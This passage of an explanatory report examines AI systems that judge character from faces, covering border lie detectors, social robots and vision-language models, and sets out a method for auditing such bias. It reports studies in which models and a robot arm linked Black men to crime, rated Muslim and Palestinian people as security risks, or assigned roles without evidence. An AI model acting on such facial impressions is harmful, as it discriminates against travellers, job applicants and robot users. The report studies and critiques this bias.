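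The TSA had meanwhile tried a version without AI, called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent some for extra screening. An official study in 2011 concluded that SPOT found more high-risk passengers than random selection did. But in 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found flaws in that study and recommended limiting the programme's funding. It cited decades of research in which people detected deception from behaviour no better, or only slightly better, than chance. In 2017 the office found that the TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behavioural signs on its revised list.

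SPOT gives reason not to assume that human screeners are a reliable alternative. It also means that training software to copy them is not enough to make the software accurate.

### Is anyone using such systems now?

The American expansion of 2026 concerns identity checks. No border or airport agency appears to have announced a trial or deployment in 2025 or 2026 of software that judges honesty, intent or emotion from travellers' faces. There is also no public evidence that any agency asks chatbots to make these judgments, although GPT-4o readily picked likely criminals from pairs of faces in the laboratory. Secrecy makes this lack of evidence less reassuring. The results of iBorderCtrl's pilot, for example, are still not public years after the project ended.

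Later research continued iBorderCtrl's ideas. The EU project TRESSPASS, which ended in 2022, studied how to give low-risk travellers lighter checks. One of its modules analysed interview videos for smiling, blinking, hand movements and leaning as possible signs of insincerity or nervousness. The project planned pilots at Schiphol airport, the port of Piraeus and the border between Poland and Belarus. According to the project's FAQ, participants would be volunteers and the results would not affect their actual border crossing. AlgorithmWatch also quotes a later project, FLEXI-cross, as planning to draw on iBorderCtrl's experience and consider its technologies, but this does not establish that FLEXI-cross adopted the lie detector.

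### Rare liars and many false alarms

Even if the lie detector were as accurate at the border as in the laboratory, most of the people it flagged would be honest, as with Wu and Zhang's criminality model. Suppose a million travellers take the interview, one in a thousand lies, and the detector correctly classifies about 74% of liars and 76% of truth-tellers. The results would be as follows.

| Travellers | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
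|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1,000 | 740 | 260 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 239,760 | 759,240 |

Only 740 of the 240,500 flags are right, or 0.3%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

*P*(lying | flagged) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of travellers who lie, *s* is the share of liars whom the software flags, and *f* is the share of honest travellers whom it flags. The example counts every error as a flag or a missed liar, although the real software would leave some answers unclassified.

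Using the unrounded figures, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated that if one traveller in 20 lies, 13.69% of flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, about one traveller in four would have to lie. They also cite a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, which concluded that even if the polygraph worked as its vendors claimed, it would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening populations with few offenders.

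If the laboratory accuracy holds, the flags can still help screeners choose whom to check. Searching the 240,500 flagged travellers would find 740 liars, while searching the same number at random would find about 240. But a flag alone does not justify believing that someone has lied. For even half of the flags to be right in this example, the software could wrongly flag only about one honest traveller in 1,350, instead of nearly one in four.

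The guard may not treat a flag so cautiously. The project acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, that a false result could lead to stigma or prejudice when the traveller later spoke to a real guard. Hall and Clapton warn that guards may defer to the software because they think it more neutral than themselves. Recruiters tend to follow biased recommendations, which suggests that this concern is realistic, though nobody has published a similar experiment with border guards and iBorderCtrl's scores.

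### Who fills the queue?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the next example, 200,000 of the same million travellers have faces that the software rates as more suspicious. They might have resting faces that resemble fear or anger, or facial paralysis that changes how they blink and smile. Hall and Clapton add trauma survivors, whose shame or dissociation the software might mistake for deceit. In each group, one person in a thousand lies, but the software flags 40% of honest people among the 200,000 and 20% of honest people among the rest. Because it flags the 200,000 more readily, it also catches more of the liars among them, 90% compared with 70%.

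| | Other faces | Disfavoured faces |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Liars flagged | 560 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
| Honest travellers flagged | 159,840 | 79,920 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.35% | 0.22% |

The software still makes 740 correct flags and 239,760 false ones, so its overall accuracy has not changed. But people with disfavoured faces, a fifth of all travellers, now make up a third of the queue for extra checks. If a lasting facial feature triggers the flags, the same honest people may end up in that queue on every trip and at every border that uses the software, which is another risk of algorithmic monoculture.

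These rates are invented. No public data show how often iBorderCtrl or AVATAR wrongly flags people with different kinds of faces, or how often guards suspect the same people without the software. It is therefore unknown whether either system would amplify guards' biases.

### How selective searches distort the records

The flags can also bias the data for the next model. Suppose guards search every flagged traveller in the example, find all the liars among them and search nobody else. The records will then contain 7 liars per 10,000 travellers with other faces and 9 per 10,000 with disfavoured faces. The true rate is 10 per 10,000 in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from whom the guards searched.

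If a developer trains a new model on these records and counts everyone else as honest, the model will learn that people with disfavoured faces lie about 29% more often. The training data will also mislabel 260 liars as honest, 240 of whom have other faces. The new model may then flag the disfavoured group even more readily, finding more of its remaining liars and missing more liars with other faces. Later training data could reinforce the bias in this way even if every search were perfectly fair and accurate.

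The direction of the bias depends on how the developer uses the records. Among searched travellers, those with disfavoured faces were less likely to be lying, because the software had flagged so many honest people in that group. A model trained only on searched travellers could therefore learn to treat disfavoured faces as a sign of honesty. The worst choice would be to store the flags as evidence of deception, since the software flagged 40% of travellers with disfavoured faces and 20% of the others.

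Real records would be less accurate than this. A search can reveal a hidden package, but it often cannot establish whether someone lied about the purpose of a trip. The guard may have to judge that after seeing the software's score. If the score makes the guard more suspicious, the label in the record partly reflects the score.

iBorderCtrl's design left room for such a loop. According to CORDIS, an analytics tool searched past data for new patterns so that the system could adapt quickly. Minkin and Brandner warn that training mostly on non-EU citizens could teach the lie detector to find people of non-European descent deceptive. The mix of people would not be enough to cause this by itself, but it could if the records also made honest members of that group look like liars. There is no public evidence that the project retrained its lie detector on the results of border searches.

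Guards could correct the records by also searching a random sample of travellers whom the software did not flag. When liars are rare, this takes many searches. In the example, the 260 missed liars are among 759,500 unflagged travellers, so guards would have to search about 29,000 unflagged travellers to find ten liars.

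## What changes when a social robot judges the person in front of it?

Social robots, such as receptionists, tutors and companions for older people, interact with people through speech, gaze and movement. A social robot acts on its own judgement, usually within seconds and in front of the person concerned, whereas hiring software and border systems pass their judgements to someone else, such as a recruiter or a guard. A robot that judges someone to be unfriendly might stand further away, say less or offer less help. The person may then respond coolly, which would seem to confirm the robot's judgement.

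### Why adapt to the user at all?

There are good reasons for a robot to treat people differently. A tutor should go at the pupil's pace, and a robot that reminds someone to take their medicine should fit in with their routine. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call this "personalisation" when a robot does it by building a user model, a stored description of one person's preferences, abilities and habits. A robot designed instead for an average user can fail people who differ from the average, and settings that users must adjust themselves favour those with time and technical skill.

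A robot's physical presence can make personalisation more effective. In one experiment that Andriella and colleagues cite, people learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from personalised tutoring by a voice or an on-screen character. Presence may also give a robot more influence when it adapts badly to someone. Studies in healthcare found that people followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's, although other studies found no difference in trust between robots and on-screen characters or smart speakers. Andriella and colleagues suspect that researchers in their field study the benefits of personalised robots more than the risks.

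None of these benefits requires judging character from a face. A robot tutor can learn a pupil's pace from the pupil's answers. At a first meeting, however, the robot has no answers yet, and the user's appearance is a tempting substitute because it is available immediately. Andriella and colleagues warn that systems with little data tend to fall back on stereotypes.

### A robot that adapts to appearance

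In *USER-VLM 360°*, Rahimi, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) built a vision-language model that takes a picture of the user and the user's question, and adapts its answer to the user's appearance. They trained it in three steps, starting from the existing model PaliGemma 2.

1. They showed the model about 117,000 face pictures with profiles that listed features such as age, gender, ethnicity or emotion. They left out any question, so the model had to learn the profile from the picture.
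2. They trained it on questions paired with a face and an answer meant for that user.
3. To reduce bias, they gave it sensitive questions with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, and trained it to prefer the acceptable one.

The resulting model answers the same question differently for different people. For a business meeting, it recommended a blazer with trousers or a skirt to one user and a suit and tie to another. When asked whether Santa Claus exists, it answered "No" for one face and "Yes" for another. The researchers also ran it on Pepper, a semi-humanoid robot, where it suggested a Middle Eastern salad for one user's lunch and chicken tikka masala for another's. It recommended basketball to one user because the game needs physical fitness, "which you seem to have".

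These answers depend on guesses that are often wrong. The larger version of the model scored 0.92 for recognising gender, 0.74 for race, 0.52 for age and 0.35 for emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Even a correct guess about someone's ethnicity does not show what they want to eat. Rahimi and colleagues therefore propose that the robot ask users whether an inferred attribute matters before relying on it. That could work for food, but it is hardly practical when a robot stands further away from people because they look unfriendly, since asking would mean telling them so.

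The researchers report a 15% reduction in bias. They measured it by scoring how closely the model's answers to 100 sensitive questions matched approved answers in wording and meaning. The questions came from the same collection used for the bias training. They tested two model sizes, each with either one set of added weights or three sets that the model switches between.

| Version | Score before bias training | Score after | Change |
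|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, one set | 0.236 | 0.271 | +15% |
| Smaller model, three sets | 0.188 | 0.119 | −37% |
| Larger model, one set | 0.268 | 0.271 | +1% |
| Larger model, three sets | 0.183 | 0.220 | +20% |

The 15% probably comes from the first row. The other rows show that the effect was inconsistent, and in one version the score fell sharply. The score also measures how the model answers loaded questions, not whether it treats people differently because of their faces. To test for that, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions with different faces and compare the answers.

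The trial on Pepper did not fill this gap, because Rahimi and colleagues report only sample answers and response times, which averaged 1.8 seconds for the smaller model and 4.2 seconds for the larger. They did not train the model to infer character. But its image-processing part was trained on images and captions, as CLIP was, so it may have picked up impressions of character based on faces, which could affect its answers.

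### Do robots treat groups differently?

The first experiments on this question used a robot arm, not a social robot. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published method that used CLIP to match objects with spoken-style commands. In a simulation, they placed two blocks in front of the arm, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face, and told it to pack "the doctor block" or "the criminal block" into a box. They ran 1.3 million trials with 62 commands.

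The robot arm packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of trials and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. It chose Black men about 10% more often when told to pack the "criminal" block than when given the neutral command to pack "the person block", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It chose women less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker". Nothing in the photographs showed anyone's job or criminal record, so the researchers counted doing nothing as the right response, which the arm did in only 33% of trials.

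With so many trials, even tiny differences become statistically significant. The researchers found significant differences between 27 of 28 pairs of groups, but the gaps ranged from less than 1 percentage point to nearly 12. They also write that the robot amplified stereotypes, by which they mean it did more harm than a robot that stayed still. They did not have people do the same task, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot was more biased than a person would be.

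Later tests came closer to what a social robot does. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked two language models how a robot should behave towards people described by nationality, religion, disability or other characteristics. In one task, the prompt listed three distances at which the robot could stand (close, moderate or far), described a person, and ended before the answer. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue with each option. A robot controlled this way would take the most likely one.

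GPT-3.5 chose a sad facial expression for amputees and for blind, mute, paralysed and Palestinian people, and happiness or surprise for everyone else. It also assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people in a factory task. Mistral 7B chose disgust for Iraqi, Muslim, Jewish and Christian people. It assigned Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people at least a 70% probability of being a high security risk, while GPT-3.5 rated almost nobody a high risk. In a rescue task, contrary to the usual pattern of prejudice, both models tended to give low priority to socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people.

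These models are several generations old, and the researchers used written labels, not faces. The results still show how a face could affect a robot's behaviour in two steps. A vision-language model like that of Rahimi and colleagues could turn a face into a label, whether "elderly" or "untrustworthy", and a language model could then use the label to choose the robot's distance or expression.

### Bias without a label

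Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues found in *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (2025) that leaving such labels out of the prompt may not be enough. A small robot called NAO showed 36 children three picture cards and asked them to describe what was happening. A vision-language model received the cards and the children's words, but not their faces, and checked each story for possible signs of low wellbeing, such as leaving a figure out. A psychologist assessed the same stories.

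The model was not accurate enough to rely on, since it found only 71 of the 258 signs the psychologist had marked. It also produced more false positives for girls than for boys, even when the researchers did not tell it the child's gender. They report false-positive rates of 5% for girls and 3% for boys. Their counts give the following unrounded figures.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Items the psychologist marked as present | 4.1% | 4.3% |
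| Items the model marked as present | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| False positives, among items the psychologist did not mark | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The psychologist marked slightly fewer items for girls than for boys, while the model marked clearly more for girls. The model's judgements were therefore more skewed than the human baseline, although only one psychologist provided it. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that girls may have told more expressive stories, which the model misread.

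The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated every item as independent. Each child contributed about 170 items, so a few unusual stories among the 17 girls could have produced much of the gap. The study also did not examine how robots judge faces, but it suggests that a robot can treat groups differently because of how people speak. In an ordinary conversation, that effect would be difficult to separate from the effect of a face.

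### Can a robot create the behaviour it expects?

A false impression of someone can change how that person behaves, which psychologists call behavioural confirmation. In *Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior* (1977), Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid paired men and women who had never met and had them talk by telephone. Each man received a photograph that supposedly showed his partner. It actually showed a different woman, and the researchers assigned attractive and unattractive photographs at random. The women did not know about the photographs.

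Judges then listened to only the women's half of each conversation. Women whose partners believed they were attractive sounded friendlier and more sociable than the others. The photographs had nothing to do with the women, so the difference must have come from how the men treated them, which means the men's attractiveness halo had produced the behaviour that seemed to justify it.

Unfavourable expectations can have the same effect. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, found that people acted more hostile when their partners expected them to be hostile. The hostility carried over to a new partner only when people had come to see it as part of their personality.

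Some psychologists argue that researchers have overstated such effects, and that expectations usually match people's behaviour because the expectations are accurate. That argument applies less to expectations based on a face, because they are barely accurate.

Andriella and colleagues describe the same loop for robots. Users adapt to how a robot treats them, and their behaviour then supports the user model that led to that treatment. The robot's performance measures would hide the problem, because its predictions would come true and its confidence would grow. The researchers cite no robot experiment that demonstrates the loop, so the case for it rests mainly on studies of people. Users might react less to a robot that treats them coolly than to a person who does, perhaps because they assume the robot is faulty. Experiments on feedback between people and AI show that people can adopt a model's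 bias, but that is different from behaving in a way that confirms the model's judgement of them.

The loop does not necessarily make a bias grow. Suppose a robot initially rates a person 10 points less friendly than they are, and behaves 10 points more coolly as a result. The person returns a share *k* of that coolness. After each meeting, the robot moves its rating part of the way, *a*, towards the friendliness it has just observed. The error then changes as follows:

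new error = old error × (1 − *a*(1 − *k*))

If *a* is 0.2, the error after ten meetings depends on how strongly the person responds.

| Share of the coolness returned (*k*) | Error after ten meetings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 10 points |
| 1.2 | 14.8 points |

When people return only some of the robot's coolness, the robot still corrects its mistake, but more slowly. The error grows only if they return more coolness than they receive. Researchers would have to measure how people respond to robots to know which row is realistic. A developer could avoid the problem by making the robot equally warm towards everyone while it learns. Its first impression would then have no effect on people's behaviour, as in the top row.

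### Many small differences

A social robot's bias may consist of slightly shorter answers, less patience and an extra half-metre of distance. None of these would justify a complaint by itself, and users rarely see how the robot treats other people. There is often no recorded decision to appeal, because no single decision seemed important. By contrast, a rejected job applicant knows the outcome, and the employer probably has a record of it. A traveller also knows when guards have searched their luggage.

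The harm depends partly on how long people use the robot. Andriella and colleagues expect the effects of a brief encounter with a robot receptionist to be easier to reverse than those of a long relationship with a robot tutor or companion. For example, a tutoring robot might underestimate a child's ability and set easier exercises. After a year, the child may really have fallen behind, and correcting the robot's user model then would not make up for the missed practice.

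Unlike a human receptionist or tutor, a robot can record exactly how far away it stood, how long it waited and what it said. If the operator kept these records, auditors could compare them across users to look for differences in treatment. But linking those differences to faces would also require pictures of the users, and many people would reasonably object to a companion robot that stored them.

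## How can an audit measure the effect of a face on a decision?

An audit can measure the effect of a face by submitting the same file several times with different faces and comparing the decisions. The studies described so far each contain parts of such an audit. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. Choose one decision and one impression, such as interview invitations and perceived competence.
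2. Choose or make faces that differ on that impression, and have people check them.
3. Put the faces into complete files with identical qualifications.
4. Have people make the same decisions about the same files.
5. Repeat the test with other prompts, image orders and model versions, and count refusals.

The audit should test a decision that the software makes in practice, because asking for an impression instead can give a different result, as it did with GPT-4o. The auditor should also publish the analysis plan in advance, because testing 20 traits at the usual 5% threshold produces about one false finding on average even if faces have no effect.

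### Choosing the faces

| Faces | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded synthetic faces | Each face has a known level of the trait | They look computer-generated, and related traits change too |
| Fully synthetic people | The auditor can vary age, sex, race and expression independently | Generated people look unusually attractive, some groups more than others |
| Edited photographs of real people | Clothes, background and lighting stay natural | Edits can alter expression or apparent age, and licences may forbid uploading the pictures |

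Lehr and colleagues used graded faces, which are best for measuring how a decision changes with each step of a trait. Their competent-looking faces also looked more masculine, so an auditor would need a second set without that difference in masculinity.

An auditor who compares fully synthetic people of different races may mistake a response to their attractiveness for a response to their race. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 550 American adults rate the attractiveness of generated faces and photographs from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from each of 23 image generators averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher, although the prompts never mentioned looks. Software that scores attractiveness also rated generated faces above photographs by a wider margin for White people than for Black people. *EEG and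 Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which people rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones and could not tell the two apart.

Edited photographs avoid much of this problem. An auditor could photograph volunteers who agree to the test, to avoid licence restrictions like those that limited Gulati and colleagues. A sensible plan would be to measure the effect with graded faces and then check that it also appears with edited photographs.

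People should rate every version of each face used in an audit on the intended trait and on attractiveness, age, masculinity and expression. Nine people checked each feature of each artificial face image that Hausladen and colleagues used, but nobody checked brightness, and the researchers found small differences in it between groups.

Software is a poor substitute for these raters. The scores from Alvero and colleagues' attractiveness programs correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61. For three recent image generators, the programs scored generated faces no higher than photographs, but people rated the generated faces as more attractive.

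### Complete files

A hiring audit should test a CV, a photograph and a job description together, since a face may matter less when the model has other information. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) built 60,800 CVs from American population statistics and produced versions with and without a synthetic profile photograph. An audit needs the version without a photograph to show whether adding any picture changes the result.

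Yu and colleagues let qualifications differ between groups as they do in the population. They then split the effect of, say, race on a score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Proxies here are details such as names and addresses. If the auditor copies one CV and changes only the face, the last two parts are zero, so any difference in the decision is a direct effect of the face. This method is simpler and more convincing, but it cannot show how much of the gap between an employer's real applicants comes from their faces.

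The files should cover strong, weak and borderline candidates. If a more competent-looking face multiplies the odds of an invitation by 1.65, a borderline candidate's chance rises from 50% to 62%, but a strong candidate's rises only from 98% to 98.8%. An audit that used only excellent CVs would find almost no effect. The audit also needs weak candidates to show whether a favoured face can get an unqualified person an interview.

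The auditor should record scores as well as decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested language models on CVs and concluded that yes-or-no decisions were not sensitive enough to reflect relevant changes in qualifications. Similarly, a face might change a score too little to alter the decision at the test's cut-off, but enough to alter it for an employer with a different cut-off.

### The human baseline

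Human participants should receive the same files, instructions and answer options as the model. Each participant should see a given CV with only one face, because a second version would reveal the purpose of the test. The model can judge both versions in separate sessions.

The auditor should compare the model with whatever it replaces, whether a single recruiter or a panel, so the baseline should cover both. If several people judge each version, the auditor can form panels of the same size as the one being replaced by drawing random sets of their answers and taking the majority vote in each.

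Participants should not see a mixture of generated faces and photographs. In a 570-person hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, some participants first saw applicants with attractive AI-generated faces. These participants then rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy than other participants rated the same candidates. Retouched photographs did not have this effect.

### Measures

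The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of files for which swapping the face changes the decision:

*F* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*d*ᵢ(high) ≠ *d*ᵢ(low)]

*N* is the number of files, and *d*ᵢ(high) and *d*ᵢ(low) are the decisions on file *i* with a face high or low on the trait. The bracket equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match.

Some decisions change even when the file stays the same, as Privacy International found with hiring platforms, so the auditor should also resubmit identical files. Suppose that swapping faces changes 30 of 200 decisions, 24 in favour of the more competent-looking face and 6 against it, while resubmitting identical files changes 12. Swapping faces then changes 15% of decisions, compared with 6% from inconsistency alone. The more competent-looking face also gains 18 more invitations than it loses, a net gain equal to 9% of the files.

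With several levels of the trait, the auditor can estimate a slope:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx* + *cq*

Here *p* is the probability of selection, *x* is the trait level in standard deviations (SD), and *q* is a qualification such as years of experience. The slopes *b* and *c* measure how strongly the face and the qualification affect selection, and *a* sets the starting level. The ratio *b*/*c* gives the effect of the face in units of the qualification. If *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.1 per year, looking one SD more competent has the same effect on selection as two more years of experience.

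The comparison with people is then

*D* = *b*(model) − *b*(people)

If *b*(people) is positive, a positive *D* means that selection depends more on the face when the model decides than when people do. *D* adapts the amplification measures described earlier to traits that vary by degree.

In Lehr and colleagues' forced-choice results, for example, *x* is the distance between the two faces and the other terms drop out. For faces 2 SD apart, GPT-4o's rate of 70% gives a slope of 0.42, and the estimated human rate of 60.4% gives 0.21. For faces 6 SD apart, the slopes are 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for humans. *D* therefore ranges from 0.21 to 0.55, so an audit should report results at each distance as well as an overall slope.

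This slope rises even when a judge only becomes more consistent, so the auditor should also compare how many points the average rating moves per SD for the model and for people.

### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose people choose the competent-looking face 62% of the time and the auditor wants to detect a model that does so 70% of the time. The number of independent judgements needed from each side is

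*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a difference this large. With *p*₁ = 0.62 and *p*₂ = 0.70, the result is 7.84 × 0.4456 / 0.0064, or about 550 judgements per side, and detecting smaller differences requires far more.

| People | Model | Judgements per side |
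|---|---|---|
| 62% | 65% | about 4,000 |
| 62% | 70% | about 550 |
| 62% | 80% | about 100 |
| 62% | 88% | about 40 |

These numbers are correct only if every judgement is independent, and repeated judgements of the same faces are not. If each pair of faces receives *m* judgements, and answers about the same pair have a correlation of ρ, the auditor should multiply *n* by roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per pair, as in Lehr and colleagues' competence test, and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the audit needs about 1,600 judgements per side, spread over 80 pairs. If a model always gave the same answer about the same pair, 600 answers about 30 pairs would provide only as much information as one answer per pair.

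Adding faces is more useful than repeating questions about the same faces. Showing people and the model the same pairs also helps, because some pairs are easier than others for both. The analysis needs to correct for the tendency of one participant's answers to resemble each other.

### Prompts, image order and refusals

A model may favour whichever image comes first, so an audit needs to show each pair in both orders. Auditors then have to decide how to count pairs where the answer changes with the order. Suppose a model consistently picks face A in 30 pairs and face B in 10, and picks whichever comes first in the other 60. Dropping the inconsistent pairs gives A a 75% share, while counting them as ties gives 60%. Counting them as ties is better because the model's lack of preference between two faces is also a finding.

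The test format can also affect the result. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models favoured CVs with women's names when choosing between two matched candidates, but came close to equal treatment when judging each CV alone. An audit should use the same format as the product and, if possible, also test the other. It should record the exact model version and repeat the test after each update, because a newer model may rely more on faces, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o.

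Refusals belong in the results because a model might refuse more often for some faces than for others. They also change how many decisions a preference affects. Suppose one model refuses to choose in 900 of 1,000 comparisons and splits the rest 95 to 5 in favour of the competent-looking face. Another never refuses and splits 600 to 400. The first has the stronger preference when it answers, but it gives the favoured face an advantage of only 90 choices, compared with 200 for the second. The outcome of the 900 refused comparisons depends on who decides them instead.

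### Changing only the face in a real photograph

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (January 2026) shows how much of this procedure is already practical. The researchers took 48 photographs of people in six occupations, including chief executive and nurse. They used an AI image editor to change only the face, making ten versions of each photograph: a man and a woman of each of five races. The clothes, pose, lighting and background stayed the same. Models then compared versions of the same photograph and chose who earned more, who was better educated, or whom they would rather ask for directions.

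For each pair of the ten groups, the researchers calculated how often one group beat the other. The table shows the favoured group's average share of wins. With 48 photographs, a model choosing at random would score about 56%.

| Model | Income | Education | Safe to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

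The models favoured men on income and women on safety. White men often won the income comparisons, and Black women usually lost them. But the prompt asked for society's likely judgements, so these results do not show what the models would do when hiring.

A second test was closer to a real decision. Each model acted as a hiring manager, received a short biography with one of the edited portraits, and recommended a salary. The researchers combined 50 biographies with 80 portraits for each occupation. Llama's recommendations differed significantly by race in all six occupations, Gemini's in three and GPT-5's in one. The direction of these differences varied between occupations. When the researchers pooled the occupations, only Llama's racial differences remained significant, though GPT-5's came close.

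The contrast suggests that a forced choice with no other information can exaggerate how much a face affects a decision based on a complete file. The biographies may not be the only reason for the difference, because the salary test also used a different question and showed one face at a time.

The researchers discarded 19.2% of the forced-choice comparisons, mostly because models refused to answer. For the safety question they discarded 35%, and the share they kept differed by about 11 percentage points between races. Dropping comparisons in which the answer changed with the image order made little difference, because these were only about 2% of the total. Describing the two images in different words changed less than 3% of the answers they kept.

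The researchers checked the editing extensively, but relied on software to do so. GPT-4o recognised the intended race and sex in 97.9% of the images it checked. Another check found that the expression had drifted in 12.1% of the edited images, but removing these left the results for the safety question much the same. The researchers also remade a quarter of the images with a different image editor and repeated some single-image questions. In 5 of 12 comparisons, the two editors gave gaps in the same direction only half the time. The samples were small, but auditors who rely on one editor could mistake its effects on the images for bias in the model.

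The study varied race and sex but not how competent or trustworthy a face looked, and it did not compare the models with people, so it cannot show whether models amplify impressions of character from faces. An auditor could adapt it by using the image editor to make the same person look more competent, then having people check the edited image and decide the same cases as the models.

### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

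A model can treat every group equally and still judge everyone without evidence. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, test for this by asking questions that a face cannot answer, such as whether someone is a doctor or a nurse, and counting "cannot tell" as the correct response. Other questions supply the evidence. If the prompt says that a candidate meets all the criteria, for example, the correct answer is to shortlist them. The researchers call the share of correct answers soundness:

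soundness = number of answers that match the correct one / number of questions

One study asked eight models 38 multiple-choice questions on hiring, law and healthcare about each of 1,505 photographs of adults. The table shows how often models assigned a role or status when they should have answered "cannot tell", and the largest gap between groups in unfavourable answers.

| Model | Soundness | Role or status without evidence | Gap between groups, in percentage points |
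|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 0.4 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 13.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% | 1.2 |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 30.6% | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 6.2 |

Llama 3.2 Vision almost always guessed a role or status, and its rate of guessing differed by only 0.7 points between groups. An audit that measured only this difference would have rated it the best of the eight.

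A small gap in percentage points can also be a large ratio. InternVL3's healthcare answers were unfavourable 0.9% of the time for Black faces and 0.1% of the time for Asian faces, a ninefold difference. But that ratio is very uncertain, because with 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1% is about one answer. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they always listed the answer options in the same order.

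In hiring, a low soundness score can reflect unsupported judgements, rejected candidates or refusals, which an auditor should report separately. The correct answer to 15 of the 21 hiring questions favours the candidate, so a model that always approved would score 71% on soundness. GPT-5.2 scored 67.4%, but refusals may have lowered its score because any answer outside the listed options counts as wrong.

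A model that answers multiple-choice questions well can still write biased responses. On 31 open-ended questions, another AI model flagged 10.0% of InternVL3's responses as biased, compared with 1.8% of GPT-5.2's.

*FairLens* uses photographs of different people, so the gaps it finds between groups could come from expression or picture quality as well as race, sex or age. But its questions work with any set of faces, so an audit could ask them about faces graded by how trustworthy they look. This would show whether a model abstains less often, or answers less favourably, when a face looks less trustworthy.

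### Screening systems and robots

For security screening, the main measure is the false-alarm rate at each level of a facial trait:

*f*(*x*) = honest people flagged at level *x* / all honest people at level *x*

The auditor has to know who is honest, so the audit should randomly assign volunteers to lie or tell the truth. Other people can rate photographs of the volunteers' resting faces for trustworthiness. If *f* rises as faces look less trustworthy, the system puts travellers with such faces at a disadvantage. Guards who judge the same recordings as the system would provide a human baseline. Editing the faces in the recordings would help separate the effect of a person's face from that of nervous behaviour, provided that the editing leaves the movements intact.

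An audit would need about 80 honest people in each group to detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 20% and 40%, and about 1,700 in each group to detect a difference between 20% and 24%. iBorderCtrl's developers tested 15 truth-tellers in total. *FairLens* already includes questions suitable for auditing chatbots, such as whether a person is likely to be picked for an extra search at a checkpoint.

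An audit of a robot needs measures of degree, such as the distance the robot keeps in centimetres, how many seconds it waits for a reply, and how warm it sounds. People who cannot see the user should rate the tone from a recording or transcript. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) describes two tests that an auditor could adapt. In one, only the pedestrian's personal characteristics change between otherwise identical driving scenes. For a robot, the auditor would keep the room and the scripted words the same and change only the face in the camera feed. The script also keeps users' reactions to the robot's coolness from changing the result.

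The other test uses existing images. The model estimates each pedestrian's characteristics and the driving conditions, and the auditor looks for links between those characteristics and the model's decisions in similar conditions. An auditor could apply this test to a robot's records, but it provides weaker evidence, because unmeasured differences between scenes may explain the links.

Repeating the same test is not enough to identify the cause of a model's choice. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), GPT models planned a robot's route to one of two human resources employees over 100 runs and consistently chose the same one. The researchers suggest that she seemed more capable because of her apparent experience, which they link to age, gender and cultural background. An audit could test this explanation by swapping those characteristics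 between the two employees while keeping their offices and experience fixed.

Andriella and colleagues recommend auditing personalised robots regularly. A robot that passes an audit on its first day may treat people differently after months of learning about them.

### What can outsiders test?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each answer, and white-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how a company developed and uses the system.

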